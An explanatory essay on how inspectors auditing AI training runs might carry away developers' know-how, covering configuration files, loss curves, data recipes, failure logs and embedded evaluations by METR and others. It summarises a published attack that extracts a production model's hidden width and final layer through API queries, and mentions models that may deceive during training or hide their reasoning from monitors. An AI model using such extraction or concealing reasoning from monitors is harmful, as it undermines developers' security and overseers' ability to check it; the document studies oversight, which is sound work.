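# Leakage of AI know-how to inspectors through audits of training runs and code

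## What an audit of an AI training run examines and how knowledge leaves with the auditor

An AI training run is the computation that produces a model from data. In an audit of a training run, an outside inspector checks how a company or state, called the host, built its model. The inspector, who may come from an international body, a regulator or an evaluation firm, reads the host's code and records to find out whether the host kept the rules it had accepted. The same records explain how to build a competitive model, so an inspector who reads them closely can leave with useful research knowledge without taking any files or documents.

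Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An earlier post, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), adds that a tendency to deceive may be visible midway through training but not at the end. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to do such assessments itself, says it is very uncertain about this. The case for auditing the run is simpler when a rule concerns training itself, because a finished model contains no reliable record of the data and computation used to train it.

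### From raw data to finished weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. Building one starts with the data pipeline, the code and choices that determine what text the model trains on and in what order. Engineers collect web pages, books and computer code, remove duplicates and junk, and choose the proportion of each kind of text. The pipeline then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The records of this stage are scripts, filter thresholds and a table of the final mixture.

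The configuration file is often short enough to read in a few minutes. It lists the hyperparameters, which are the settings engineers choose for the run: the number and width of the model's layers, how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights (the batch size), and how large each adjustment is (the learning rate). Teams usually arrive at these values through many smaller runs. The experiment log for those runs lists the combinations that failed as well as the few that worked.

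The main run then repeats one step many times across thousands of chips. The model takes in a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program scores these predictions with the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. For each weight w, the program calculates how the loss L changes with w and moves w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the new value is w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate.

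The loss curve plots the loss over the course of training. It falls steeply at first, then slowly for a long time, and sometimes spikes where training became unstable. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment. After a bad spike, the engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint, skip some data and resume training. They record the decision in a log or a chat channel.

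At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the engineers train it further in a phase called post-training. They train it on example answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in practice environments, a grader scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Apollo Research proposes that an outside assessor examine the example datasets, the environments, the reward signals, the recorded attempts and the developer's own account of how it responded to warning signs. An assessor who sees one of these records tends to need further information to understand it. Apollo notes that to make sense of the recorded attempts, the assessor has to know the training objective, several hyperparameters and how the developer filters out bad attempts.

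Developers use internal tools throughout this work, including dashboards, schedulers that allocate the chips, debugging programs, and hand-tuned code that makes the chips run faster. An inspector may need some of these tools just to open the records.

### What an inspector would check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical treaty that would cap the computation in a training run or forbid certain training data or algorithms. Inspectors would also check that a developer carries out its safety tests properly.

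Even the cap on computation, which sounds like the least intrusive of these rules, can expose figures that developers guard. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. With 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, a little above the roughly 10²⁵ that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. An inspector who does this calculation has learned N and D. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

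*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another way to check the cap, called "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The inspector then needs less detail about the model but must trust the registry. One proposed test of the registry is to rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides accept as secure.

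Rules that forbid something tend to expose more to an auditor than rules that require something. The host can show that a safety test took place by producing the test and its results, but to show that no forbidden text entered the training pipeline, it may have to open much of the pipeline. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims, meaning that it takes far more evidence to establish that something is absent than that it is present.

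In all these cases the host could alter its records before the inspector arrives. To make such changes detectable, the host can hand over a commitment early. This is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file that does not reveal the file's contents. If the host later shows the file, the inspector recomputes the fingerprint. A match proves that the file has not changed since the commitment was made, though a record that was false from the start will also match.

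### What an inspector learns along the way

An inspector learns some explicit knowledge, which a person can write down and pass on as text, numbers or code. For example, a configuration file might show that the learning rate rises for the first two thousand steps and then falls along a particular curve. An inspector who reads this can repeat it in one sentence, and a competent engineer elsewhere can use it the same afternoon.

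Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people acquire through practice or shared work and find hard to put into words. An experienced engineer who sees a spike in the loss curve, for example, can often tell whether to wait or go back to a checkpoint. A written rule captures little of this judgement, but an inspector who sits beside the engineer for some weeks and asks about her decisions will absorb part of it. Audits that rely on interviews can pass on tacit knowledge in the same way, but the interviews also help the auditors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A host that forbids such conversations therefore protects its tacit knowledge but makes it harder for auditors to notice what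 they have missed.

An auditor can also pick up negative knowledge, which is knowledge of the approaches the host tried and abandoned. For example, an experiment log might show that a promising design trained well at small scale but failed at large scale three times, at great expense. A rival who hears of this can avoid paying to find it out. Negative knowledge is usually explicit and can be brief ("that design fails above a certain size"), but no one could learn it from the finished model, which contains only what worked.

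### Why searches and network monitors find nothing

Someone stealing a model's weights has to move a large amount of data out over a network or on a storage device. At two bytes each, 200 billion weights fill 400 gigabytes. A host can monitor the network, limit the rate of outgoing traffic and search bags at the door.

Apollo Research distinguishes developer secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that can fit into a few sentences, such as algorithmic details, the model's architecture and the sources of reinforcement-learning data. The firm thinks it is quite feasible to contain the first kind by having the evaluator work on the developer's own machines and limiting how fast data can leave them. Network controls can't make an evaluator forget the second kind, so the standard remedy is a non-disclosure agreement that penalizes using the knowledge.

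Apollo considers this less alarming than it may sound, because other industries already give outsiders similar access. Financial auditors routinely see figures that could move markets, chip manufacturers handle the designs of competing clients, and security firms get access to critical code. These are fair precedents for one company letting in another under a shared legal system. They are much less useful when the inspector is a citizen of a rival state, because a host that suspects a breach would have to sue in a court the rival controls or persuade the rival government to punish someone whose leak had benefited it.

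### The transparency-security tradeoff

A host must reveal information to show that it complies, and revealing it may weaken the host. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and say its severity depends on three things: how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond what the rule needs, and how much the other side could already find out on its own. A check that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no tradeoff. There would also be no tradeoff if foreign intelligence services had already collected everything the inspector might see.

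Two historical cases show how the tradeoff can obstruct inspections or prevent them from being established. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers who might attack it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. The biological case is closer to AI because the secrets at stake belonged largely to ordinary companies that had broken no rule.

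Training records can leak know-how to an inspector for three reasons. Harack and colleagues judge that algorithms are potentially extremely sensitive. They also observe that most details of AI development are invisible from outside by default, so an inspector would see much that satellites and power meters cannot detect. And a person who opens a file to check one line also sees the lines around it. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about inspectors who walk through a data centre, because human senses take in only the layout, hardware and cabling, which the inspectors came to see. That optimism does not extend to people who read code. The report calls these readers "assessors" and discusses having them examine code, data and models inside tightly controlled facilities.

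Wasil and colleagues propose that an international team visit an AI developer to check whether it runs authorised code, whether it tests its models and applies safeguards as promised, and whether its staff have safety or security concerns. The team would review code, compare practice with the developer's written safety commitments, audit documents and training records, and interview key personnel. The nearest precedent they find is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work inside sensitive nuclear sites, though AI inspectors would deal mostly with software and would need specialised expertise in AI. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might receive only enough access to establish that no unauthorised run is under way, without seeing exactly which tasks the machines perform.

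That limit is much less clear for code than for a data centre. An inspector has to read an algorithm to recognise that it is forbidden, and the expertise this requires also helps the inspector learn quickly from everything else on the screen. Wasil and colleagues point to privacy-preserving technologies still in development but do not discuss the problem further. They also list concealing code and intellectual property among the ways to evade an inspection, yet an inspector may be unable to tell whether a host is hiding a file to protect a trade secret or to conceal a violation.

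Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, because a test loses its value once the developer can train for it. The host therefore cannot run every check itself on the inspector's behalf.

### Who inspects today

No international inspectorate for AI appears to exist, and the treaty literature treats it as something for the future. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of research before use. They added that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

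The nearest existing practice to such an audit is embedded evaluation, in which an outside assessor works inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Leading companies committed to this in September 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI followed in November with assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The material overlaps heavily with the records of a training run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data, technical documentation and discussions with researchers, with each assessor's access depending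 on the evaluation.

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. One person familiar with the talks said the sticking point was information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property but that an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

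Embedded evaluation carries a milder risk of leakage than treaty inspection. Companies choose their evaluators, which experts quoted by NDTV consider a threat to independence, but this also lets them turn away anyone they suspect of working for a competitor. A state that accepts treaty inspectors may have to admit inspectors from the rival state it fears most.

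## Judging what each record would be worth to a rival

Before a host admits an inspector, it needs a list of the records the audit might cover, with an estimate of what a competitor would gain from reading each one. Without such a list, it has no good basis for showing one file and refusing another, and will probably refuse too much.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of giving outside evaluators access to AI models for testing. Its matrix, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, gives an indicative severity rating for each pairing of six types of access with seven categories of risk. The access types range from sending queries to a model to seeing its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The matrix is too coarse for an audit of a training run because it treats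 training data as one type of access. A rival might prefer a one-page table of the proportions in which the host mixed its training text to the text itself, which is vastly larger. The framework also leaves out government regulators, so its ratings don't cover an inspector who answers to a rival state.

The host therefore has to assess each record separately. A rough formula for a record's value to a rival at time t is V = S × u × p(t). S is what the rival would save if it could use the record immediately and in full. The fraction u is the part of that saving the rival could get without the host's other records, and p(t) is the chance that the rival hasn't yet learned the same thing another way. All three are guesses, but writing them down separately lets the host see which one the result depends on most.

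The inventory needs protecting too, because even a bare list of experiment names can give away what a company is working on. METR, the evaluator now embedded at Anthropic, published a separate report in November 2026 on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary.

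### Architecture

The architecture is the design of the network: how many layers it has, how wide they are, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. The sizes describe one model and are of little use to anyone building a different one. But a skilled reader can also learn of a new kind of layer, or a new way for the model to work through a problem, and u is high for such an idea because a rival can test it at small scale in its own code within days.

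Outsiders can already learn some of the sizes. At each position, a language model computes a list of h numbers, where h is the width of its final layer, and multiplies that list by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary in only h independent directions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) sent many queries to OpenAI's public interface, reconstructed the scores and counted the directions. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small models and also recovered the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. For less than $20, they extracted the whole final table of both small models. The attack recovers only one layer and doesn't reveal the design of the rest. OpenAI later restricted the feature that made it possible. Still, a host that lists the width of a released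 model among its most valuable secrets may be guarding something a rival could once have learned for little money.

News that a design works can be valuable even without the details. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" and also worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. His worry assumes that rivals might change direction because of a rumour, and an inspector who has read the design could tell them much more.

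### Hyperparameters

The learning rate is a single number and seems easy to steal, but its worth to a rival depends on how the rest of the network is set up. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how, under the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider. Another scheme for scaling the network's parts, called μP, keeps the best rate nearly constant across widths, so engineers can find it on a narrow model, which is cheaper to train, and use it on a wide one.

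μP lowers the value of a leaked learning rate in two ways. A rival that uses μP can find its own rate with a few small runs, so S is small. A rival with the standard setup may get a bad result if it copies a rate from a host that uses μP, because the same rate has a different effect in the two networks. The complete configuration file is worth more than its values would be separately, because they work together and someone has paid to establish that.

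Individual configurations also go out of date quickly. METR's report lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An inspector who memorised the first model's settings would have been two models behind by the end of October. Methods for choosing the settings stay useful for longer, and a host should list them separately.

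### What a loss curve gives away

A loss curve can reveal the size of a training run. If the horizontal axis counts tokens, it shows how many tokens the model was trained on. If the axis shows dates, anyone who also knows the number of chips can estimate the total computation from the run's duration.

Restarts are easy to spot in a loss curve. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, the line breaks off, often just after a spike, and a second line starts at the earlier checkpoint's step and loss. A reader who counts these breaks learns how stable the host's training is and how much work it throws away.

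Changes in the learning rate also show in the loss curve. At a high rate each adjustment overshoots, so the weights hover around a good solution without settling into it. When engineers cut the rate, the weights settle closer to that solution and the loss falls quickly for a while. A long gentle slope with a steep drop near the end therefore suggests that the host held the rate steady and cut it late, whereas a smooth decline throughout suggests a gradual reduction. The curve's raggedness hints at the batch size, because small batches produce noisier measurements. A sudden shift in level with no spike may mark a change in the data.

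Some plots reveal more than others. *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters* (2018) reports a learning-rate range test on a small image classifier, which tries a range of learning rates to find reasonable ones. Anyone who sees the resulting plot can read the usable rates directly from it. In the same experiment, the loss on data held back from training showed signs of overfitting (the model memorising its examples) that the training loss did not. A host that shows only the training loss therefore reveals less, but an inspector then has less evidence of problems in the run.

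Working backwards from a loss curve to the training settings has firm limits. One comes from weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Learning rate and weight decay combine into a quantity called the effective learning rate. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) finds that when batches are small, runs with the same effective learning rate follow matching loss curves and reach similar final performance. Doubling one of the two settings and halving the other would leave the curve nearly unchanged, so a reader could not recover either value from it. With large batches, the learning rate matters by itself and the ambiguity shrinks.

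The model's size is just as hard to recover. Researchers often describe the final loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N and D again count weights and training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, a model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would reach a loss of about 1.84. Doubling the number of weights lowers that by only about 0.012. A somewhat different mixture of text could easily change the loss by more, so a reader who doesn't know the data cannot tell the two models apart.

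No published experiment appears to have recovered a run's full settings from its loss curve alone. The case that curves are dangerous rests on reasoning like that above, which supports a moderate rating. A curve helps a rival little in building a model (u is low), but it shows how far along the host is, which a rival government might value more than a rival company would. This information matters less once the host releases the model and everyone can test it. A host can also blur or rescale a curve before showing it, as discussed in the later section on sanitized summaries.

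### The data pipeline

The training data is too large for an inspector to memorize, so the inventory should concentrate on the recipe. A rival that learns the proportions in which the host mixes its data sources can try them on its own text the next day. A filter threshold is less useful to a rival, because a score of 0.7 from the host's quality classifier means nothing without the classifier.

In July 2025, the data-labelling firm Surge AI was found to have left a spreadsheet in an open online folder. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reported that the spreadsheet named more than 120 websites that contract workers should use while helping to train Anthropic's Claude and more than 50 that they should avoid. The approved sites included Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic. A competitor could easily have thought of sites like these itself. It would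 have wanted the questions the workers wrote, the standard for a good answer and evidence of which examples improved the model, none of which a list of websites contains.

The banned sites on the list included Reddit, which had recently sued Anthropic over alleged misuse of its data, and the article suggests that licensing or copyright concerns probably explain the bans. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which its contractor had drawn up independently. A record of data sources can therefore be very useful to a plaintiff even if it is worth little to a rival laboratory. The host should record legal and competitive harm separately, or it may end up citing trade secrecy to keep an inspector away from a legal problem.

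Data recipes probably stay useful longer than hyperparameters, because the stock of good text changes gradually and a filter that removes junk this year will remove most of next year's. Practice environments for reinforcement learning are likely to lose their value sooner than data recipes, because a model learns nothing more from an environment once it solves every task in it.

### Internal tools

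The code that keeps thousands of chips busy can be worth as much as a research idea. Suppose a run costs $300 million and the chips do useful arithmetic at 40% of their maximum speed. Tools that raise this to 50% cut the cost to $240 million, and they make the same saving on the next run.

An expert who reads the tools can take away the trick that made the difference, such as a way of overlapping calculation with communication between chips, but not the tools themselves. They are long and so closely fitted to the host's chips, network and other software that even a complete copy might take a rival months to adapt. The figure of 50% is useful too, since a rival stuck at 40% would learn from it that more is possible. Tricks specific to one chip lose most of their value when the next generation of chips arrives, and the host can rate them low from the start if a rival state cannot buy the same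 chips.

### Logs of failed experiments

Suppose the host tried 40 design changes at half a million dollars each, and three of them worked. A rival that reads the log can skip the 37 failures and save $18.5 million. The time saved may matter more. If the host ran four experiments at once and each took two weeks, the failures took about 18 weeks.

A rival needs very little else to use a log of failed experiments, because deciding not to try something requires no code or data. The log is less reliable than it looks, though, because a design that failed at one scale, or with a badly chosen learning rate, may succeed under other conditions. A rival that trusts the log will never find out. Failures caused by a shortage of memory on old chips also become irrelevant when the chips change, while those with a mathematical cause remain relevant.

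Researchers seldom publish what didn't work, so this knowledge has fewer ways of reaching a rival than most. A host might therefore reasonably rank the log above the configuration file of its current model, although the file looks far more secret.

### What Anthropic withholds from METR

Company practice gives some evidence of how developers rank these records. The Wall Street Journal reports that when Anthropic gave six METR employees access in October 2026, it told its staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which it said had a high risk of leaking. A Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Of the three, only architecture concerns how to build a model, while withholding the other two protects customers and the company's legal position.

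Accounts differ slightly on how the exclusion works. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic may have removed the same categories of material from METR's publications, in which case METR could have seen it first. The instruction to staff suggests that METR doesn't see it at all.

The November report on research speed shows a second level of protection, for records that a company will show but not publish. According to Mowshowitz's extracts, METR saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data efficiency, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. It held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly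 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

METR saw the company's records of headcount and of which staff members had contributed which advances. A rival could use these records as a recruiting list. They would be easy to leave out of an inventory because they contain no technical detail, and a host that thinks of secrets as code and numbers might share them without scrutiny.

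These choices are evidence of what a company fears, which may differ from what a rival would gain. A company also has reasons to withhold information that embarrasses it. Anthropic's exclusion of architecture also weakens the audit, because a design can be both a trade secret and a source of risk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 say they had warned inside the company that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. An outside evaluator who may not ask about architecture can't investigate their warning directly. Under a treaty that forbade certain designs, the same exclusion would leave the inspector very little to inspect.

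### How long a secret keeps its value

Every estimate so far depends on p(t), the chance that the rival is still ignorant. The best available guide to p(t) is the speed of algorithmic progress, or how fast better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year, with a range from onefold (no progress) to 50-fold.

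A rival that learns today of a hypothetical method that cuts the computation for a run to a third would save $200 million on a run that would otherwise cost $300 million. At sixfold progress a year, the field gains a factor of three in ln 3 / ln 6 = 0.61 years, or 7.4 months. As a simplification, we can treat this as the half-life of the secret, so that the rival has an even chance of finding the method or an equivalent within that time. The expected saving on a run that starts t months from now is then $200 million × 2^(−t/7.4).

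| Algorithmic progress per year | Half-life of the secret | Expected saving today | Expected saving in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | unlimited | $200 million | $200 million |
| 6× | 7.4 months | $200 million | $65 million |
| 50× | 3.4 months | $200 million | $17 million |

Epoch's estimate is so wide that over a year the same secret could keep all its value or lose more than nine-tenths of it. The half-life is also an assumption. Epoch measures how fast methods improve in total, but a rival can improve quickly through other discoveries without ever finding the secret method. If those discoveries work alongside the secret method, it stays valuable for longer than the table suggests.

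METR's findings suggest that the records would lose their value sooner. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR is confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute. If rivals sped up equally, the half-life in the middle row would fall to about four months and the expected saving after a year to about $23 million. That assumption is doubtful, because the figure comes from one company and a rival with weaker AI tools would not rediscover things at Anthropic's pace. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

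A host choosing safeguards can use this calculation to decide when to show a record. If the half-life is around seven months, showing a record a year late removes about two-thirds of its value to a rival. The delay does little harm to an audit of whether a past run stayed under a limit on computation, but it would ruin an audit meant to stop a dangerous run in progress.

### Ideas that spread without inspectors

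Sceptics of strict secrecy argue that most of this knowledge gets out anyway. Researchers publish, change employers and talk to friends, so an inspector adds little to the leakage that the host already tolerates. The argument is clearly right for some records. The work on learning rates described above is public, so a company that keeps its learning rate secret is protecting something that rivals could work out with published methods.

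Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, give one measure of how fast AI methods spread. OpenAI released the first in September 2024 without publishing its training method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published an account of how it had trained the model by reinforcement learning. The two companies are in different countries and share few staff. The Wall Street Journal reports that the industry has since widely adopted the approach.

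The case is less reassuring than the four months suggest. OpenAI's product launch showed everyone that the approach worked, and it followed a period of internal development whose results outsiders could not see. A method that only makes training cheaper may never be visible in a product. Rivals would then have no launch to react to, and the secret could last far longer.

Hiring is harder to measure, but it can give competitors many sources for the same method. If 200 employees know a method and a tenth of them leave for competitors each year, 20 people a year take it with them, along with the practical skill to use it. A careless inspector would add only one more source. But if the rival is a foreign state whose laboratories recruit almost nobody from the host, the inspector may be the first person to reveal the method to it.

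A host therefore need not worry much about revealing the dimensions of a released model, or settings that a rival could find using published methods. It has more reason to worry about its log of failures and the efficiency tricks that a rival could not learn by examining the product, especially when the inspector comes from a country where the host's own staff rarely move.

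## Judging what an inspector can remember and pass on

A record may be very valuable to a rival and still be safe to show if nobody could memorize it. After valuing its records, the host therefore has to estimate how much of each one an inspector could remember, and how much of that would still be useful after she passed it on.

### What fits in a person's memory

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Forty training settings at about six bits each take up about 240 bits, which fit on a note card. Six bits can distinguish 64 values, enough to give a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.01 to within about 6%, which is probably as close as a rival would need.

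The weights are about 33 billion times larger than the settings, which take up 240 bits. That is 72 decimal digits, or roughly seven phone numbers. Few people could learn that at a glance, but an inspector on a week-long visit could memorise eight settings a day and write them down in her hotel each evening, so a ban on taking notes would barely slow her down.

Thomas Landauer, in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), estimated from memory experiments that people retain only one or two bits a second while studying. At two bits a second, the forty settings would take two minutes to memorize and the weights about 127,000 years. Laboratory rates like these are good only for orders of magnitude, but that is enough to show that an inspector could memorize the settings and not the weights.

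| What the inspector would have to remember | Assumptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 trillion at 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² |
| The training code, word for word | 200,000 lines of 40 characters | 64 million |
| Forty settings, written out with their names | 40 lines of 25 characters | 8,000 |
| Forty settings, values only | 6 bits each | 240 |
| Which 3 of 40 known designs worked | 9,880 possible combinations | 13.3 |

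The last row uses the earlier example of a host that tried 40 design changes and found three that worked. A rival with the same 40 ideas needs to learn only which three to pursue. That is slightly less information than a four-digit PIN, and in the example it saves the rival $18.5 million. A rival that had not thought of the designs would need a description of each, which could fit on a page or two.

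A record's size protects it only if someone would need the whole record to use it, as with the weights. The training code is 64 million bits, but its size protects it less than it appears to, because an inspector can remember the main idea without memorizing the lines.

Expertise also reduces what an inspector has to remember. If 30 of the 40 settings are the values everyone uses, an expert needs to remember only the ten unusual ones. Recording which ten they are takes about 30 bits and their values take another 60, so the total falls from 240 bits to 90. A novice cannot do this, because she doesn't know which values are usual. A host could ask for inspectors with less expertise, but they would also be worse at spotting a violation.

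An inspector's faulty memory gives the host only limited protection. An inspector may remember a learning rate of 0.003 as 0.0003, but a rival can test both values on a small model. Errors matter more when testing is expensive, as it is for a setting that affects only the largest training runs. Inspectors who worked as a team can also correct each other's memories afterwards.

### Copying a laser

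*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is the classic study of knowledge that is hard to pass on in writing. Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new carbon dioxide laser from Canada. The device was fairly simple, and its inventors had published descriptions of it. Collins asked the builders where they had got their information and whether their lasers worked.

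He found nobody who had built a working laser either from published articles alone or by learning from a go-between who had never built one. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some groups failed even with that contact.

One reason was that the builders didn't know which details mattered. In his later work, Collins gives the example of the wires connecting the electrical components. Some had to be short, and early on even people with working lasers did not realise this. A visitor who copied the layout could get it right without knowing why. Some laboratories also guarded what they knew by answering visitors' questions truthfully and volunteering nothing else.

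Collins found a similar pattern in a study of Russian and Western physicists, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Western groups took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating. A team from Glasgow succeeded after spending time with the Moscow group. Collins blamed part of the delay on missing tacit knowledge and another part on mistrust of the Russian results.

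Both studies are small and rely heavily on interviews and observation. The groups that arranged visits may also have been keener or better funded than those that used only the articles, so the visits may have contributed less to their success than it seems. Those differences are less able to explain why the go-betweens failed. That failure matters most for inspections, because an inspector who has watched engineers train a large model but has never trained one herself is in the go-between's position.

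### Designing a bomb and building one

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined the historical record of nuclear weapons and interviewed their designers. They argue that tacit knowledge is so important to the work that the weapons would, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented" if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. Anyone who started again later would partly have to reinvent the bomb rather than simply copy it.

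The main historical case is Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures to the first recruits in April 1943, which show that the basic idea of the bomb was already in place. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join because he thought the design would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first staffing plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

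Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from practical problems that the physicists had underestimated. They had expected to buy a gun from the military to fire two pieces of uranium together, but nobody made one that was fast and small enough. They also had to learn how to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles. Their early work on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, was too mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, supplied most of the simple intuitions that gave them a physical understanding of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in The Independent that technological skill had been just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

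A copier would face less difficulty than this, because Los Alamos was solving many of the problems for the first time. In 1944 its scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the gun design, and they abandoned the plutonium gun that July. A rival told this result in one sentence could have avoided the same dead end without any bomb-making skill.

Written knowledge can also take a newcomer a long way towards a design. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists to design a bomb from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose them for their ignorance of the subject. They produced a design that experts considered credible. Nobody built it, so we can learn little from the experiment about the skills that occupied most of the staff at Los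 Alamos.

The Soviet bomb is the closest historical case of someone taking a design out with them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949. The four-year delay can't be attributed to missing hands-on know-how alone, because a country needs much besides knowledge to build a bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists several of these needs, including plutonium or enriched uranium, processing plants, money and institutions able to run a large project. The Soviet Union had to build its reactors before it had any plutonium, so we can't use the delay to judge how much a good written description helped.

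### Why AI methods may travel better on paper

Much more of the knowledge is explicit in AI than in laser building. Someone making a laser had to construct a physical device from an article, whereas an engineer who receives a complete training program can run it, and it will carry out every step, including those whose importance nobody noticed. The inspector leaves without the program, but the rival's engineers already have their own and may need only a description of what to change.

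There is some direct evidence that a description can be enough to reproduce a result. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published its account of R1's training, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that they had reproduced the central effect in a small model that plays a number game. They put the cost at under $30. They did not need to visit DeepSeek, but they had free software, a ready-made model to start from and experience of similar work. Training a small model to play one game also presents few of the problems of a run on thousands of chips.

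Craft is likely to matter for those problems. Programs that simulate nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because they are long, detailed and entirely written down. MacKenzie reports that American designers in the late 1980s used programs of 100,000 to a million lines. The designers said that the programs left out major pieces of physics and that they had to adjust the code to fit the results of real explosions. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it, and sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Having the code did not give a newcomer the judgement to know when to trust it.

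A team training a large model needs the same kind of judgement to decide whether a result from small runs will hold in a big one. It is unclear how much of a leading developer's advantage comes from this judgement. No one seems to have studied AI laboratories the way Collins studied laser laboratories.

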